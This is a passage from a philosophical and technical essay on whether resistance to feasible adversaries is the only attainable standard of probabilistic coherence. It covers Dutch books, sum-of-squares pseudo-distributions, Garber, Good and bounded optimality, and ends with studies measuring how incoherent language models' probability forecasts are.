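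The ladder theorem has three parts. First, the largest profit per dollar that a bettor can guarantee with bets on at most k sentences equals the distance to coherence of the least coherent group of that size. This follows from applying the minimax argument to each group. Second, this profit never falls as k grows, and it reaches the full degree of incoherence when k is the number of sentences. Third, checking any fixed level k takes polynomial time, but checking the top level, where k is the number of sentences, is NP-complete.

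The language model's forecasts of the share's return are coherent at level two. Any two of the probabilities 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 are consistent, and a bettor needs all three to guarantee a profit. Incoherence can also first appear at a much higher level. Suppose exactly one of ten election candidates will win, and an agent has credence 0.11 in each candidate winning. Any nine of these credences add up to 0.99, which leaves 0.01 for the remaining candidate, so a bettor limited to nine sentences can't guarantee a profit. A bettor who can use all ten sells the agent a $1 ticket on each candidate for a total of $1.10, pays out $1, and makes 10 cents, or one cent per dollar staked.

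In the four-vertex colouring example, where every three vertices are coherent but all four are not, the fault also first appears at level ten. A bettor can find it using the four sentences that each state that one vertex is red and the six clauses that each state that two vertices are not both red.

Checking a fixed level takes polynomial time because the number of groups grows only as a fixed power of the number of sentences. For 300 sentences there are 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three, which a computer can check quickly. But there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ groups of ten. Dragonevskiy shortens the search by considering only groups that match a rule of inference, such as a sentence and its negation, or two sentences and their conjunction.

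Checking a few sentences at a time is feasible only if the sentences are also short or their logical relations are known beforehand. A group of k clauses with three literals each involves at most 3k basic sentences, so for fixed k the bettor can check every combination of their truth values. But one long compound sentence can mention hundreds of basic sentences, and deciding whether any world makes such a sentence true is NP-complete. An agent with credence 0.5 in a disguised contradiction is incoherent about a single sentence, and the error may still be infeasible to find.

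The ladder theorem is about checking credences that somebody else supplies, so Dragonevskiy goes too far in inferring from it that any bounded agent, human or machine, can be coherent only up to some level. An agent that reads all its credences off a few hundred stored worlds is coherent at every level and needs little computation. The inference is more plausible for an agent whose credences must also respond to evidence, but the theorem does not cover that case.

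### What local coherence buys

Local coherence gives some protection when an agent reasons in steps. If a conclusion follows from several premises, coherence requires the agent's doubt about the conclusion, meaning 1 minus its credence, to be no greater than its doubts about the premises added together. Ernest Adams made this observation the basis of a logic of probable reasoning. Dragonevskiy extends it to agents that break the rule by at most δ at each step. If the starting premise has doubt d, and every one of n steps uses up to m further premises with doubt at most ε each, then the doubt about the final conclusion is at most

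d + n(mε + δ).

Suppose an agent has credence 0.99 in every premise and an error of at most 0.005 per step, and each step uses one further premise. After ten steps its doubt is at most 0.01 + 10 × 0.015 = 0.16, so its credence in the conclusion must be at least 0.84. After 66 steps the bound reaches 1 and no longer restricts the agent. Checking individual steps is therefore useful for short arguments but does little to constrain credence in the conclusion of a long one.

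The gap between local and full coherence can also be very large. Consider constraints that each specify whether an odd or an even number of three given basic sentences is true. Barak, Hopkins and colleagues (2016) note in *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* that if there are many more randomly generated constraints of this kind than basic sentences, no world is likely to satisfy much more than half of them. Yet when there are many basic sentences, any small group of the constraints can almost certainly be true together.

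Now suppose an agent is certain of every constraint. A bettor who checks only a few constraints at a time finds no incoherence, but one who sells the agent a $1 ticket on each constraint makes nearly 50 cents on every dollar staked, in every world. The second bettor needs no more skill, only the freedom to bet on all the constraints at once. The number of sentences in a portfolio is therefore a poor guide to how much computation the bettor must do.

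### Pseudo-distributions

Computer scientists have a stronger test that still takes polynomial time. In place of small groups of sentences, it looks at simple formulas that can involve all the sentences together. Write +1 for a basic sentence that is true and −1 for one that is false. An ordinary probability distribution gives an expected value to every polynomial in these variables. Barak and Steurer (2014), in *Sum-of-Squares Proofs and the Quest toward Optimal Algorithms*, describe objects that imitate such expected values up to a chosen degree ℓ. A degree-ℓ pseudo-distribution assigns a number to every polynomial of degree at most ℓ, under three conditions:

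- the number for a sum is the sum of the numbers, and multiplying a polynomial by a constant multiplies its number by the same constant;
- the constant polynomial 1 gets the number 1;
- the square of a polynomial never gets a negative number.

The square of each basic variable must also behave as 1, since (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. Every probability distribution meets these conditions, but so do some assignments that don't come from any distribution.

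In a small example, three people, X, Y and Z, each vote yes or no. An agent has the same credence q in each of the sentences "X and Y vote differently", "Y and Z vote differently" and "X and Z vote differently". With only two possible votes, at most two of the sentences can be true, so coherence requires q to be at most 2/3. But any two of them can be true together, so a bettor limited to two sentences can't guarantee a profit even when q = 1.

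If x, y and z stand for the votes, the number of pairs that differ is

(9 − (x + y + z)²) / 4.

A square is never negative, so this number is at most 9/4. A degree-2 pseudo-distribution must satisfy this bound, so q is at most 3/4. The argument does not include the fact that three odd numbers have an odd sum, which makes the square at least 1 and the number of differing pairs at most 2. The table gives the guaranteed profit per dollar for three kinds of bettor.

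| Credence q in each sentence | Bettor limited to two sentences | Bettor limited to degree-2 proofs | Unrestricted bettor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.033 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.133 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.333 |

The bettor in the third column and the unrestricted bettor both sell a ticket on each sentence. They differ only in how much profit they can prove in advance.

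Raising the degree allows longer proofs and removes more pseudo-distributions. Barak and Steurer give a theorem for systems of polynomial equations whose solutions lie within known bounds. For any such system, either a pseudo-distribution of degree ℓ satisfies the equations or a refutation of degree ℓ exists, but not both. The refutation derives −1 from a sum of squares and the equations, which proves that the equations have no solution. This theorem has the same form as de Finetti's, with the refutation in place of the Dutch book. A computer can find whichever exists in time n^O(ℓ), which is polynomial when ℓ is fixed. For true-or-false variables, degree 2n is enough to catch every contradiction, but the computation is then as large as a search through all the worlds.

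Barak and colleagues interpret pseudo-distributions as the beliefs of an observer with limited computing power. They imagine a random graph in which each pair of vertices is joined with probability ½. Somebody then plants a clique in it by choosing a set of vertices and joining every pair within the set. The graph determines whether vertex 17 belongs to the planted clique, so an observer with unlimited computing power would have credence 0 or 1. An observer who can't find the clique might start with the clique's share of the vertices, which is 0.01 for a clique of 100 in a graph of 10,000, and go a little higher if vertex 17 has unusually many neighbours. These credences are right on average over many graphs made this way, and they change sensibly with whatever the observer can calculate.

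Pseudo-distributions can also describe something that doesn't exist. In a purely random graph with n vertices, the largest clique almost always has only about 2 log n vertices. Barak and colleagues prove that, at any fixed degree, there is almost always a pseudo-distribution that treats the graph as if it contained a clique of nearly √n vertices. In a graph with a million vertices, these two sizes are on the scale of 40 and 1,000. The pseudo-distribution gives each vertex a plausible probability of belonging to the nonexistent large clique. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that can rule out cliques much smaller than √n, so anyone with limited time may be unable to avoid this mistake.

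The random constraints about odd and even numbers are a clearer failure. Dima Grigoriev constructed pseudo-distributions under which all of those constraints are certain, even though little more than half can be true at once. The constraints are linear equations in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so a computer can quickly expose the contradiction by elimination, the method schools teach for simultaneous equations. An agent can therefore satisfy the sum-of-squares standard at every fixed degree and still be incoherent in a way that another polynomial-time method detects.

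### Gains that a limited agent can certify

Applying the same idea to the agent's own choices leads to a theory of rational betting. *Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality* (Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues, 2017) starts from a version of probability theory in which an agent, Alice, decides which gambles to accept. A gamble is a function that assigns a gain or loss to each outcome. In the classical theory, she must accept every gamble that can never lose and refuse every gamble that always loses. She must also accept any sum of gambles she accepts separately. These rules yield the usual laws of probability.

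The rules are hard to follow when outcomes are points in a continuous space and gambles are polynomials. For example, Alice should accept 4x⁴ + 4x³y − 3x²y² + 5y⁴, where x and y are unknown real numbers, because it can never be negative. This is not obvious until it is rewritten as (2x² − 2y² + xy)² + (y² + 2xy)². Deciding whether a polynomial can ever be negative is NP-hard in general, but deciding whether it is a sum of squares takes only polynomial time. Benavoli and colleagues therefore require Alice to accept the gambles that are sums of squares and to refuse those that always lose and whose negatives are sums of squares. She may accept or refuse any other gamble, as long as her choices do not combine into a loss that she could certify in this way.

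Their standard lets Alice accept some gambles that are certain to lose. They cite the polynomial x²y²(x² + y² − 1) + 1, which is never negative but is not a sum of squares. Elementary calculus shows that its smallest value is 26/27, so a gamble in which Alice pays the polynomial's value would cost her at least 26/27 of a unit whatever the values of x and y. She may still accept it under their standard because no sum of squares proves the loss. Anyone who can do the calculus could sell her the gamble and be certain of a profit.

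Sums of squares are one of several possible restrictions. *Computational Complexity and the Nature of Quantum Mechanics* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2019) defines a general standard called P-coherence, which replaces the set of all gambles that never lose with a chosen class whose membership a computer can check in polynomial time. In *Bernstein's socks and polynomial-time provable coherence* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2019), the certificate is a positively weighted sum of products of terms already known to be non-negative, and linear programming can find it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon also argue that quantum theory is itself a P-coherent theory of probability, but the betting framework does not depend on this much larger claim.

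Their main theorem is that if a P-coherent agent accepts a gamble that always loses, but whose loss it cannot certify, then no ordinary probability distribution fits its choices. Only a distribution that gives some outcomes negative probability can reproduce them. An agent can therefore satisfy P-coherence perfectly and still be open to a sure loss, so P-coherence is not a rougher form of ordinary coherence in the way that a degree of incoherence of 0.01 is.

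This standard also affects a careful agent's prices. If Alice is coherent in the classical sense and must now certify that each deal is safe, the highest price at which she will buy a gamble can only fall, and the lowest price at which she will sell one can only rise. Suppose she knows nothing about the three voters and is asked to sell three $1 tickets, one for each pair of voters, that pay if the pair votes differently. She can safely sell the set for $2, because at most two tickets will pay. If she can certify safety only with degree-2 sums of squares, she must ask for at least $2.25. She then misses safe trades at prices from $2 up to $2.25, but she does not lose money on the tickets she sells.

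## Is resistance to feasible adversaries the only attainable standard?

No algorithm is coherent about arithmetic, and an agent that learns about hundreds of connected sentences probably can't stay coherent in a practical amount of time. One response is to require only that the agent resist feasible adversaries, bettors who can compute their strategy within a stated limit, usually polynomial time. Logical induction, the proposal by Garrabrant and colleagues, is one version of this standard. A bolder claim is that no other standard is attainable. The argument for it has four premises.

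1. A norm binds only those who can meet it.
2. No physical agent can be fully coherent over a rich language while respecting its evidence.
3. Incoherence is bad because somebody can exploit it.
4. Only feasible adversaries can exploit it.
5. Therefore, resistance to feasible adversaries is the only attainable standard.

The argument isn't valid as it stands. The premises imply that nobody is required to be fully coherent, and that the only incoherence worth avoiding is the kind a feasible adversary can exploit. They don't mention any rival standard, so they can't show that every rival is unattainable, and they don't show that an agent can attain resistance to feasible adversaries. Critics also dispute each premise.

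### Ideals that nobody can meet

A familiar idea in ethics is that a norm binds only those who can meet it. Nobody has a duty to save two people drowning at opposite ends of a lake if there is time to reach only one. In 1986, two philosophers published books that applied similar reasoning to belief. Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* that logic is a theory of what follows from what, not of how to reason, and that somebody who drew every trivial consequence of their beliefs would only clutter their mind. In *Minimal Rationality*, Christopher Cherniak argued that an agent need not make every sound inference open to it but must make some, because a creature that made none would hardly count as having beliefs.

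Those who defend coherence as a standard distinguish instructions from evaluations. In *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004), David Christensen defends it as an ideal for judging how rational someone's credences are, without blaming anyone for falling short. Similarly, the rules of chess determine whether each position is a win, a loss or a draw with perfect play, and computers have worked out the answer for positions with up to seven pieces. A move that turns a won position into a lost one is bad even if no human could have seen why.

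Declan Smithies holds that everyone has justification for being certain of every logical truth, even people whose limited abilities prevent them from using that justification. Lyle Zynda argued in 1996 that an unattainable ideal needs a way to compare how close imperfect agents are to it. Staffel's work on degrees of incoherence provides such comparisons and identifies benefits of moving closer to the ideal.

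If an ideal need not be attainable, however, it is unclear why it should require complete knowledge of logic but not of everything else. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, calls this asymmetry absurd. He thinks not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. Smithies can reply that thought alone is enough to find the prime, 1,000,003, but not the number of volumes. That difference is real, but it doesn't explain why a person with better things to do is irrational not to work out the prime.

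Ranking agents by coherence alone can also give strange results. Someone who becomes certain of a remote digit of π through a lucky guess may be perfectly coherent, while someone who gives each of the ten possible digits a credence of 0.1 is not. Yet most people would trust the second reasoner more. An evaluation of an agent therefore has to consider how it arrived at its credences as well as how well they fit together.

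The principle that norms must be attainable is plausible for norms that tell agents what to do, but doubtful for norms used to evaluate them. Christensen could agree that limited agents should aim to resist feasible adversaries and still judge them by how far they fall short of coherence.

### How much is out of reach

Cherniak illustrated the limits on physical agents by calculating that a computer that checks each line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton could not finish the table for 138 independent sentences in 20 billion years. Harman made a similar point about learning. To be ready to update one belief on any combination of 30 possible pieces of evidence, an agent would need to store about a billion probabilities.

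Both figures assume a crude method. Finger and De Bona's program can handle some problems with hundreds of basic sentences without checking every world. A Bayesian network can replace Harman's billion numbers with a few small tables if each piece of evidence depends directly on only a few other things.

Full coherence is provably impossible for a language that includes arithmetic. For finitely many basic sentences, the impossibility depends on P differing from NP and on the agent having to handle any list of sentences it is given. The premise that full coherence is unattainable is therefore most secure for agents that cannot control which questions they face.

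### Losses without an opponent

Many philosophers have doubted that exploitation is what makes incoherence bad. In *Coherence*, Skyrms lists Hilary Putnam, Henry Kyburg and Clark Glymour among those who object that a person is unlikely to meet a cunning enough bettor. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter asked whether a rational person must act as if facing such a bettor when there isn't one. Skyrms replies that these worries concern a "dramatic device" and do not affect the underlying logic.

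On Ramsey's view, an incoherent agent values the same thing differently under different descriptions. Someone with credence 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in a dry day would pay $1.20 for a pair of $1 tickets, one on each. But exactly one ticket will pay, so the pair is another description of $1. Ramsey's diagnosis is convincing when the agent can easily see that both descriptions fit the same thing. A $1 ticket on a very long tautology is also guaranteed to pay $1, but if an agent would need centuries to discover this, offering 50 cents seems more like ignorance than inconsistency.

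An incoherent person can also suffer a sure loss without an opponent. Suppose the same person is planning a garden party. Hiring a marquee costs $600 and saves $1,000 if it rains, while hiring sunshades costs $450 and saves $1,000 if it is dry. By the host's credences, the marquee is worth $700 and the sunshades $500, so the host hires both. Together they cost $1,050 and save $1,000 whatever the weather, so the host is certain to lose $50. The hire companies set their prices without knowing anything about the host's beliefs.

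Many inconsistencies never cause a loss, because ordinary circumstances aren't designed to exploit an agent's weaknesses as a cunning bettor's offers are. But an inconsistency can cause a loss even if no one is able to compute it. If an engineer is certain of the properties of a bridge's materials, and these imply that the bridge will collapse, then it will collapse even if the calculation showing this is too long for anyone to do. The premise that only feasible adversaries can exploit incoherence is therefore reasonable for bettors but false for losses in general. Even among bettors, some feasible adversaries don't know they are winning, such as the one who sells tickets on graph colourings.

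Accuracy gives a reason to avoid incoherence that doesn't depend on bets or losses. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce argued that credences should be coherent because, for any incoherent set, some coherent set is closer to the truth in every possible world. The result about the Brier score is an example. MacFie points out that, for ordinary uncertainty, a Dutch book exists exactly when some other set of credences scores better whatever the truth is.

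An agent who cares about the truth for its own sake therefore has a reason to avoid even incoherence that no bettor can exploit. But finding the better credences may be at least as hard for the agent as finding the Dutch book is for a bettor. This suggests an accuracy version of the feasible standard, under which an agent is at fault only for errors that a feasible method would have corrected.

### From a bettor's profit to a better credence

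If the questions come from a fixed source that does not react to the agent, the accuracy version and the betting version are closely connected. Let F(x) be 1 if sentence x is true and 0 if it is false, and let f(x) be the agent's credence in it. A bettor buys g(x) tickets on the sentence, where g(x) is between −1 and 1 and a negative number means selling. The bettor's average profit per question is

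δ = E[(F − f)g],

where E is the average over the questions from the source. If δ is above zero, the agent can improve by changing its credences from f to f + δg:

E[(F − f − δg)²] = E[(F − f)²] − 2δ² + δ²E[g²] ≤ E[(F − f)²] − δ².

The agent's average squared error falls by at least δ². If a new credence is below 0 or above 1, moving it to the nearest limit reduces the error further. Conversely, if another method h has an average squared error lower by ε, a bettor who buys h(x) − f(x) tickets on each question makes an average profit of at least ε/2. A feasible bettor can therefore profit from the agent if and only if the agent has a feasible way to become more accurate.

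Prime numbers give a simple example. About one in 14 whole numbers near a million is prime, so an agent that does no arithmetic might have credence 0.07 that any given number there is prime. A bettor who can tell odd from even sells tickets on the even numbers and buys them on the odd ones, making about 7 cents per question on average. The agent can copy this strategy by lowering its credence to 0 for even numbers and raising it to 0.14 for odd ones, which reduces its average squared error from 0.066 to 0.061, though other bettors would require further corrections.

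| What the bettor can check | Credences that leave no average profit |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the number | 0.07 for every number |
| Whether it is even | 0 if even, 0.14 if odd |
| Whether 2, 3 or 5 divides it | 0 if one of them does, 0.27 if none does |
| Whether it is prime | 0 or 1 |

The table also shows a drawback of the standard: it changes with the adversary. A credence of 0.07 that 1,000,003 is prime is faultless against a bettor who does no arithmetic but a mistake against one who looks at the last digit. MacFie makes this dependence explicit by treating every credence as conditional on the resources available for computing it. As more computation becomes available, a credence can become unreasonable even though the agent has received no new evidence. Someone who wants to know whether an agent is rational, without reference to adversaries or resources, will find this unsatisfying.

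The same calculation shows that an agent can attain the standard in this setting. Suppose it starts with credence ½ in everything, so its average squared error is 0.25. Whenever some bettor in a given class can make at least 5 cents per question on average, the agent adopts the correction, which lowers its error by at least 0.0025. The error can't fall below zero, so after at most 100 corrections no bettor in the class can make that much. The agent then computes each credence by running at most 100 of the bettors' strategies, which takes at most roughly 100 times as long as running one. The calculation doesn't guarantee that finding those strategies will be quick.

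### When the bettor chooses the questions

An agent may be unable to resist feasible bettors who choose the questions after studying its program. Suppose the agent must name a price, in polynomial time, for the claim that some world satisfies a given list of clauses. MacFie cites a 2007 result by Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma, which implies that, unless P = NP, some polynomial-time bettor makes more than a fixed amount at infinitely many question lengths.

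In simplified form, the bettor uses the agent's own method to find its mistakes. Suppose the method searches for a world that satisfies a list of clauses, and gives a high credence if it finds one and a low credence if it doesn't. The bettor writes a new list of clauses that describes a list of length n, a world that satisfies that list, and the steps by which the agent's method fails to find such a world. The new list is satisfiable exactly when the method fails on some satisfiable list of length n. The bettor then runs the agent's method on the new list.

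- If the method finds a satisfying world, that world spells out a satisfiable list on which the method fails. The bettor buys a cheap ticket on that list, knowing that it will pay.
- If the method finds nothing, the bettor buys a cheap ticket on the new list itself. The ticket pays if the method fails on any satisfiable list of length n, and if P differs from NP, this must happen at infinitely many lengths.

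The bettor may lose a little at lengths where the method never fails. MacFie also defines a form of arbitrage in which the bettor makes more than negligible gains at infinitely many lengths and more than negligible losses at only finitely many, and notes that it is unclear whether an agent can avoid it. Still, a feasible agent can't necessarily resist feasible adversaries. This bettor needs more time than the agent, because the new list is longer than the lists it describes. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the difficulty by giving their agent far more time than any bettor it resists, and by counting a strategy as exploitation only if its losses are bounded and its gains are unlimited.

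Preparing for the worst question also gives the agent little reason to become informed. MacFie observes that an agent judged by its largest squared error on any question can do no better than credence ½ in everything, unless it can solve the problem exactly. A credence of ½ has a squared error of 0.25 whether the answer is yes or no. To do better on every question, the agent would need every credence to be on the correct side of ½, and rounding its credences would then answer every question correctly. By this measure, an agent that answers all the easy questions correctly and gives ½ to the rest is no better than one that always gives ½. MacFie therefore prefers to average over the questions that come up in practice, which amounts to betting "against nature".

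A badly informed agent can also meet other versions of the standard. If resistance means only that no bettor has a Dutch book against the agent, an agent that is certain of a single possible world passes against every bettor, feasible or not. If it means that no bettor profits on average, an ignorant agent passes when the bettors are equally ignorant.

### Hacking's personal possibilities

Other proposals are based on the agent's own knowledge rather than the bettor's abilities. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage described a person asked to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory of probability, the person would have to calculate the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for such costs, but suspected that this would lead to paradox.

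Ian Hacking answered the same year in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. Credences are then at fault only if they lead to a loss in every situation the person has not ruled out. Hacking also allowed that somebody may know p, and know that p implies q, without knowing q, because they have not put the two together.

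An agent with credence 0.8 in A and 0.6 in "A or B" meets Hacking's standard as long as it has not noticed that A implies "A or B". Once it notices, it has to change a credence. A bettor who notices the implication before the agent does can still take 20 cents from it, so Hacking's standard differs from resistance to adversaries.

Whether the standard is easy to meet depends on what counts as ruling a situation out. An agent might accept each colouring rule for a large graph without having worked out what the rules jointly imply. If its possibilities are only the worlds that obey all the rules it accepts, checking its credences against them is the same NP-complete problem as before. If it may also treat as possible any situation it has not worked through, the standard is easy to meet, but an agent that never works anything through also meets it. Hacking's remark about p and q suggests the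 second, more lenient reading. Garber objects that making coherence relative to a person's logical knowledge preserves little of the mathematical structure of probability theory and introduces the disputed notion of knowledge.

### Good's changing probabilities

I. J. Good let probabilities change through calculation alone, and called such probabilities "evolving" and later "dynamic". After a minute's thought, a chess player may become more confident that a position is won, although nothing on the board has changed. As Garber interprets the proposal, someone who learns that a hypothesis h implies some evidence e should give e probability 1 on the assumption that h is true, and then make their other credences as coherent as they can. Coherence becomes a goal for the end of inquiry, and the agent only has to make progress towards it.

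Garber objects that Good's rule gives the agent too little guidance. Suppose the agent's credence is 0.5 in h and 0.3 in "h and e", and it then discovers that h implies e. The two credences must now be equal. The agent could lower the first to 0.3, raise the second to 0.5, or raise both to 0.7. Good's rule therefore does not determine whether the discovery counts against h, for it, or neither.

Good's rule also can't explain how long-known evidence comes to support a new theory. In 1915 Einstein showed that his field equations explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Because the anomaly already had probability 1, it also had probability 1 given the theory. According to Garber, the rule then requires no change in Einstein's confidence in the theory, yet his discovery surely increased it.

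### Garber's local problems

Garber's own solution is to give up a single language for all of science. He compares the Bayesian method to a hand-held calculator. For each problem, the user enters only the relevant sentences and treats each as basic, including sentences such as "h implies e". That sentence is true in only some of the calculator's worlds, so an agent can have a credence of 0.2 in it and still be coherent relative to those worlds. Local coherence, as defined earlier, instead tests every small group of sentences against their real logical relations.

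Suppose, with invented numbers, that Einstein had credence 0.2 in his theory. His credence that the theory implied the anomaly was 0.6 if the theory was true and 0.1 if it was false, so his overall credence in the implication was 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2. When he discovered that the implication held, ordinary conditioning would raise his credence in the theory to 0.12/0.2 = 0.6. In general, such a discovery supports a theory exactly when the agent considers the implication more likely if the theory is true than if it is false.

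To make "implies" mean something, Garber adds a rule:

P(A and B and "A implies B") = P(A and "A implies B").

This means the agent gives no credence to the possibility that A is true, A implies B, and B is false. He proves that the rule still allows credences strictly between 0 and 1 in every sentence of the form "A implies B", except where A is a tautology and B is a contradiction. He also warns that adding more rules of this kind would bring the agent closer to logical omniscience.

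Garber's agent can be uncertain about hard mathematics, but it must still give probability 1 to every tautology of its local language. It can check this world by world when the language has ten basic sentences, but with 300 it faces the original NP-complete problem, so the standard is attainable only if the local problem is small or has a convenient structure. Meeting the standard also doesn't protect the agent from better-informed bettors. Somebody who had already derived the anomaly from Einstein's theory could buy a $1 ticket on the implication for 20 cents and be sure of making 80 cents.

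Garber's standard is therefore a counterexample to the claim that only resistance to feasible adversaries is attainable. Scientists and engineers do analyse small problems coherently. They may still lose to someone who knows more mathematics, but the argument needs a further reason why this loss matters more than the benefits of reasoning coherently about the problem at hand.

### The best program for a given machine

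Savage's worry about the time and effort of thinking suggests a more ambitious standard. Good distinguished between maximising expected utility as if thinking took no time or effort and maximising it with that time and effort taken into account, which he called type II rationality. Type II rationality seems to lead to a regress, because deciding how long to think also takes thought.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoid the regress by evaluating programs from the outside. They take a machine M, a class of environments E and a measure of success U. Each program l that M can run produces some behaviour, and V is the average success of that behaviour in those environments. A program is bounded optimal if it achieves the highest value:

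l* = argmax V(l, M, E, U), where l ranges over the programs M can run.

The agent only has to run a program that happens to strike the best balance, without calculating how much to calculate. A machine with a finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one must be the best. Requiring only that a program run in polynomial time does not guarantee that a best one exists, since a method that takes n³ steps might always do worse than one that takes n⁴.

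Because the exact optimum depends on small details of the machine, Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as the best program on the original machine in all sufficiently complex environments. They illustrate the approach with an automated mail sorter, which has to read each address before the letter reaches the bins. Slower but more accurate reading is worthwhile only until the sorter starts to miss that deadline.

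A bounded-optimal program may be incoherent, and feasible bettors may be able to exploit it. If removing an inconsistency takes a second of computing and the inconsistency loses one cent a year, the best program will probably not remove it. But in an environment full of bettors, the best program will guard against exploitation where this is worth the time. On this view, exploitation matters because it is one of many things that can reduce an agent's success. The program doesn't need to have credences.

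Bounded optimality is attainable in the sense that some program has it, but finding that program may be harder than anything the program has to do. MacFie's standard for mathematical credences has the same difficulty. He assumes that the person comparing methods can always carry out the analysis, admits that this is untrue, and keeps the assumption because including that person's uncertainty would restart the regress. Bounded optimality also requires a designer to decide which environments are likely. The designer's opinions about this may be incoherent too, so part of the problem moves from the agent to the designer.

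### What can be defended

The argument is most convincing for an agent that has somewhat more computing time than the bettors it faces and answers questions from a source that does not react to it. Such an agent can reduce every bettor's average profit to a few cents per question. If it has not, a modest amount of extra computing would make its credences more accurate. Christensen and Joyce could both accept this version of the argument, which does not depend on the principle that norms must be attainable or on the claim that incoherence is bad only because somebody can exploit it.

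Resistance to feasible adversaries is not the only attainable standard, because small problems allow full coherence, Hacking's standard is attainable on its lenient reading, and every finite machine has a bounded-optimal program. But if an agent aims to be accurate about the questions it bets on, any attainable standard that lets a feasible bettor profit steadily from the agent also lets the agent be less accurate than it could be. Russell and Subramanian's standard takes into account whether the improvement is worth the extra computing, while resistance to bettors does not.

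## How incoherent language models are when tested

Researchers can ask a language model for thousands of probabilities, without showing it its other answers, and calculate what a bettor could win from the inconsistencies. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in separate conversations, how likely Russia was to control at least 70 per cent of Donbas at the end of October 2026 and how likely it was to control at least 75 per cent. The model gave 60 per cent for the first and 80 per cent for the second, although the second can't happen without the first. A bettor who bought a ticket paying $1 on the first for $0.60, and sold one on the second for $0.80, would be sure of making at least $0.20. Nobody placed these bets, and tests of this kind use the profit only to measure incoherence.

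### Fourteen questions about a stock

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-date pairs from late 2025. Each model received the stock's previous 60 daily returns and had to forecast the next one. The researchers divided the possible returns into four ranges: a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a rise of less than one standard deviation, and a larger rise. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. Each question was asked in a new session with no access to the other answers. The researchers then used a linear program to calculate the degree of incoherence, which is the largest profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee. Across all the variations, they collected 365,100 answers.

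The average profit ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. This profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent list, so making a list coherent required moving its worst probability by an average of about 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and about 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

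The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their Brier scores lay between 0.1966 and 0.2157, while answering ½ to everything would score 0.25. The accuracy and coherence rankings largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some agreement is inevitable because incoherence makes the Brier score worse. For example, moving Mistral Small's answers to the nearest coherent lists would improve its score by at least 0.1994²/14, or about 0.0028, however the stocks performed. The accuracy comparison is less reliable because several of the models may have had the later returns in their training data.

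The complexity of checking coherence can't explain these results. A model needs only four probabilities that add up to 1, one for each range, and can get the other ten by addition. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in a single query, its incoherence fell to about the level that rounding would produce. Randomness wasn't the main cause either, since 95 per cent of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

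Questions that link several events made the answers less coherent. For pairs of stocks, the researchers added 16 questions about joint outcomes, such as both stocks falling sharply. This raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024, more than GPT-OSS-120B's average in the basic test. Adding questions can never lower incoherence, so the researchers also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely they were connected. In the more closely connected sets, four joint probabilities had to add up to the probability of one stock's return falling in a given range. The profit was about 0.001 higher for these sets, and a similar comparison across two days gave a difference of 0.002.

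Irrelevant details had a larger effect, in some cases raising the profit about tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar added these details as short notes from the person requesting the forecast. Two notes were among the most damaging: one expressed optimism, and the other said the requester knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70 per cent. Mentioning a phone battery at 70 per cent or a morning coffee also increased incoherence. Optimism about a stock might conceivably be evidence, but a coherent forecaster would then adjust all 14 probabilities together.

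Giving the model useful information did not always make its forecasts more coherent. Listing how often past returns had fallen in each range did, but telling the model to count them itself and then apply its judgement made the forecasts much less coherent. Adding a news headline about the company also made them less coherent. These variations used only GPT-OSS-120B, and all the forecasts were about stock returns, so the sizes of the effects may differ for other models or subjects.

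### Separate conversations and single dialogues

Filbry and colleagues found the same contrast between separate and joint questions in forecasts about politics, business and war. They used 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules: an event and its negation must have probabilities that add up to 1, a narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one, and rewording a question must not change the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke all three rules when the questions came in separate conversations. The last column gives the profit per dollar staked that follows from its answers.

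| First question | Answer | Second question | Answer | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? | 50% | Will somebody who is not a Democrat win it? | 55% | 0.025 |
| Will Nvidia's shares close below $150 on any day in 2026? | 80% | Will they close below $140? | 90% | 0.050 |
| Will a conflict between India and Pakistan directly cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will its death toll reach four figures? | 10% | 0.035 |

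The researchers also tested Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model, and Qwen 2.5 32B, an older open-weight model from Alibaba. In separate conversations, violation rates exceeded 50 per cent for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single conversation, the rates fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

These rates count small deviations the same as large ones. Some of the reworded questions also differ in meaning. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's answers of 70 per cent for "block" and 60 per cent for "strike down" are coherent, but Filbry and colleagues list them as a violation.

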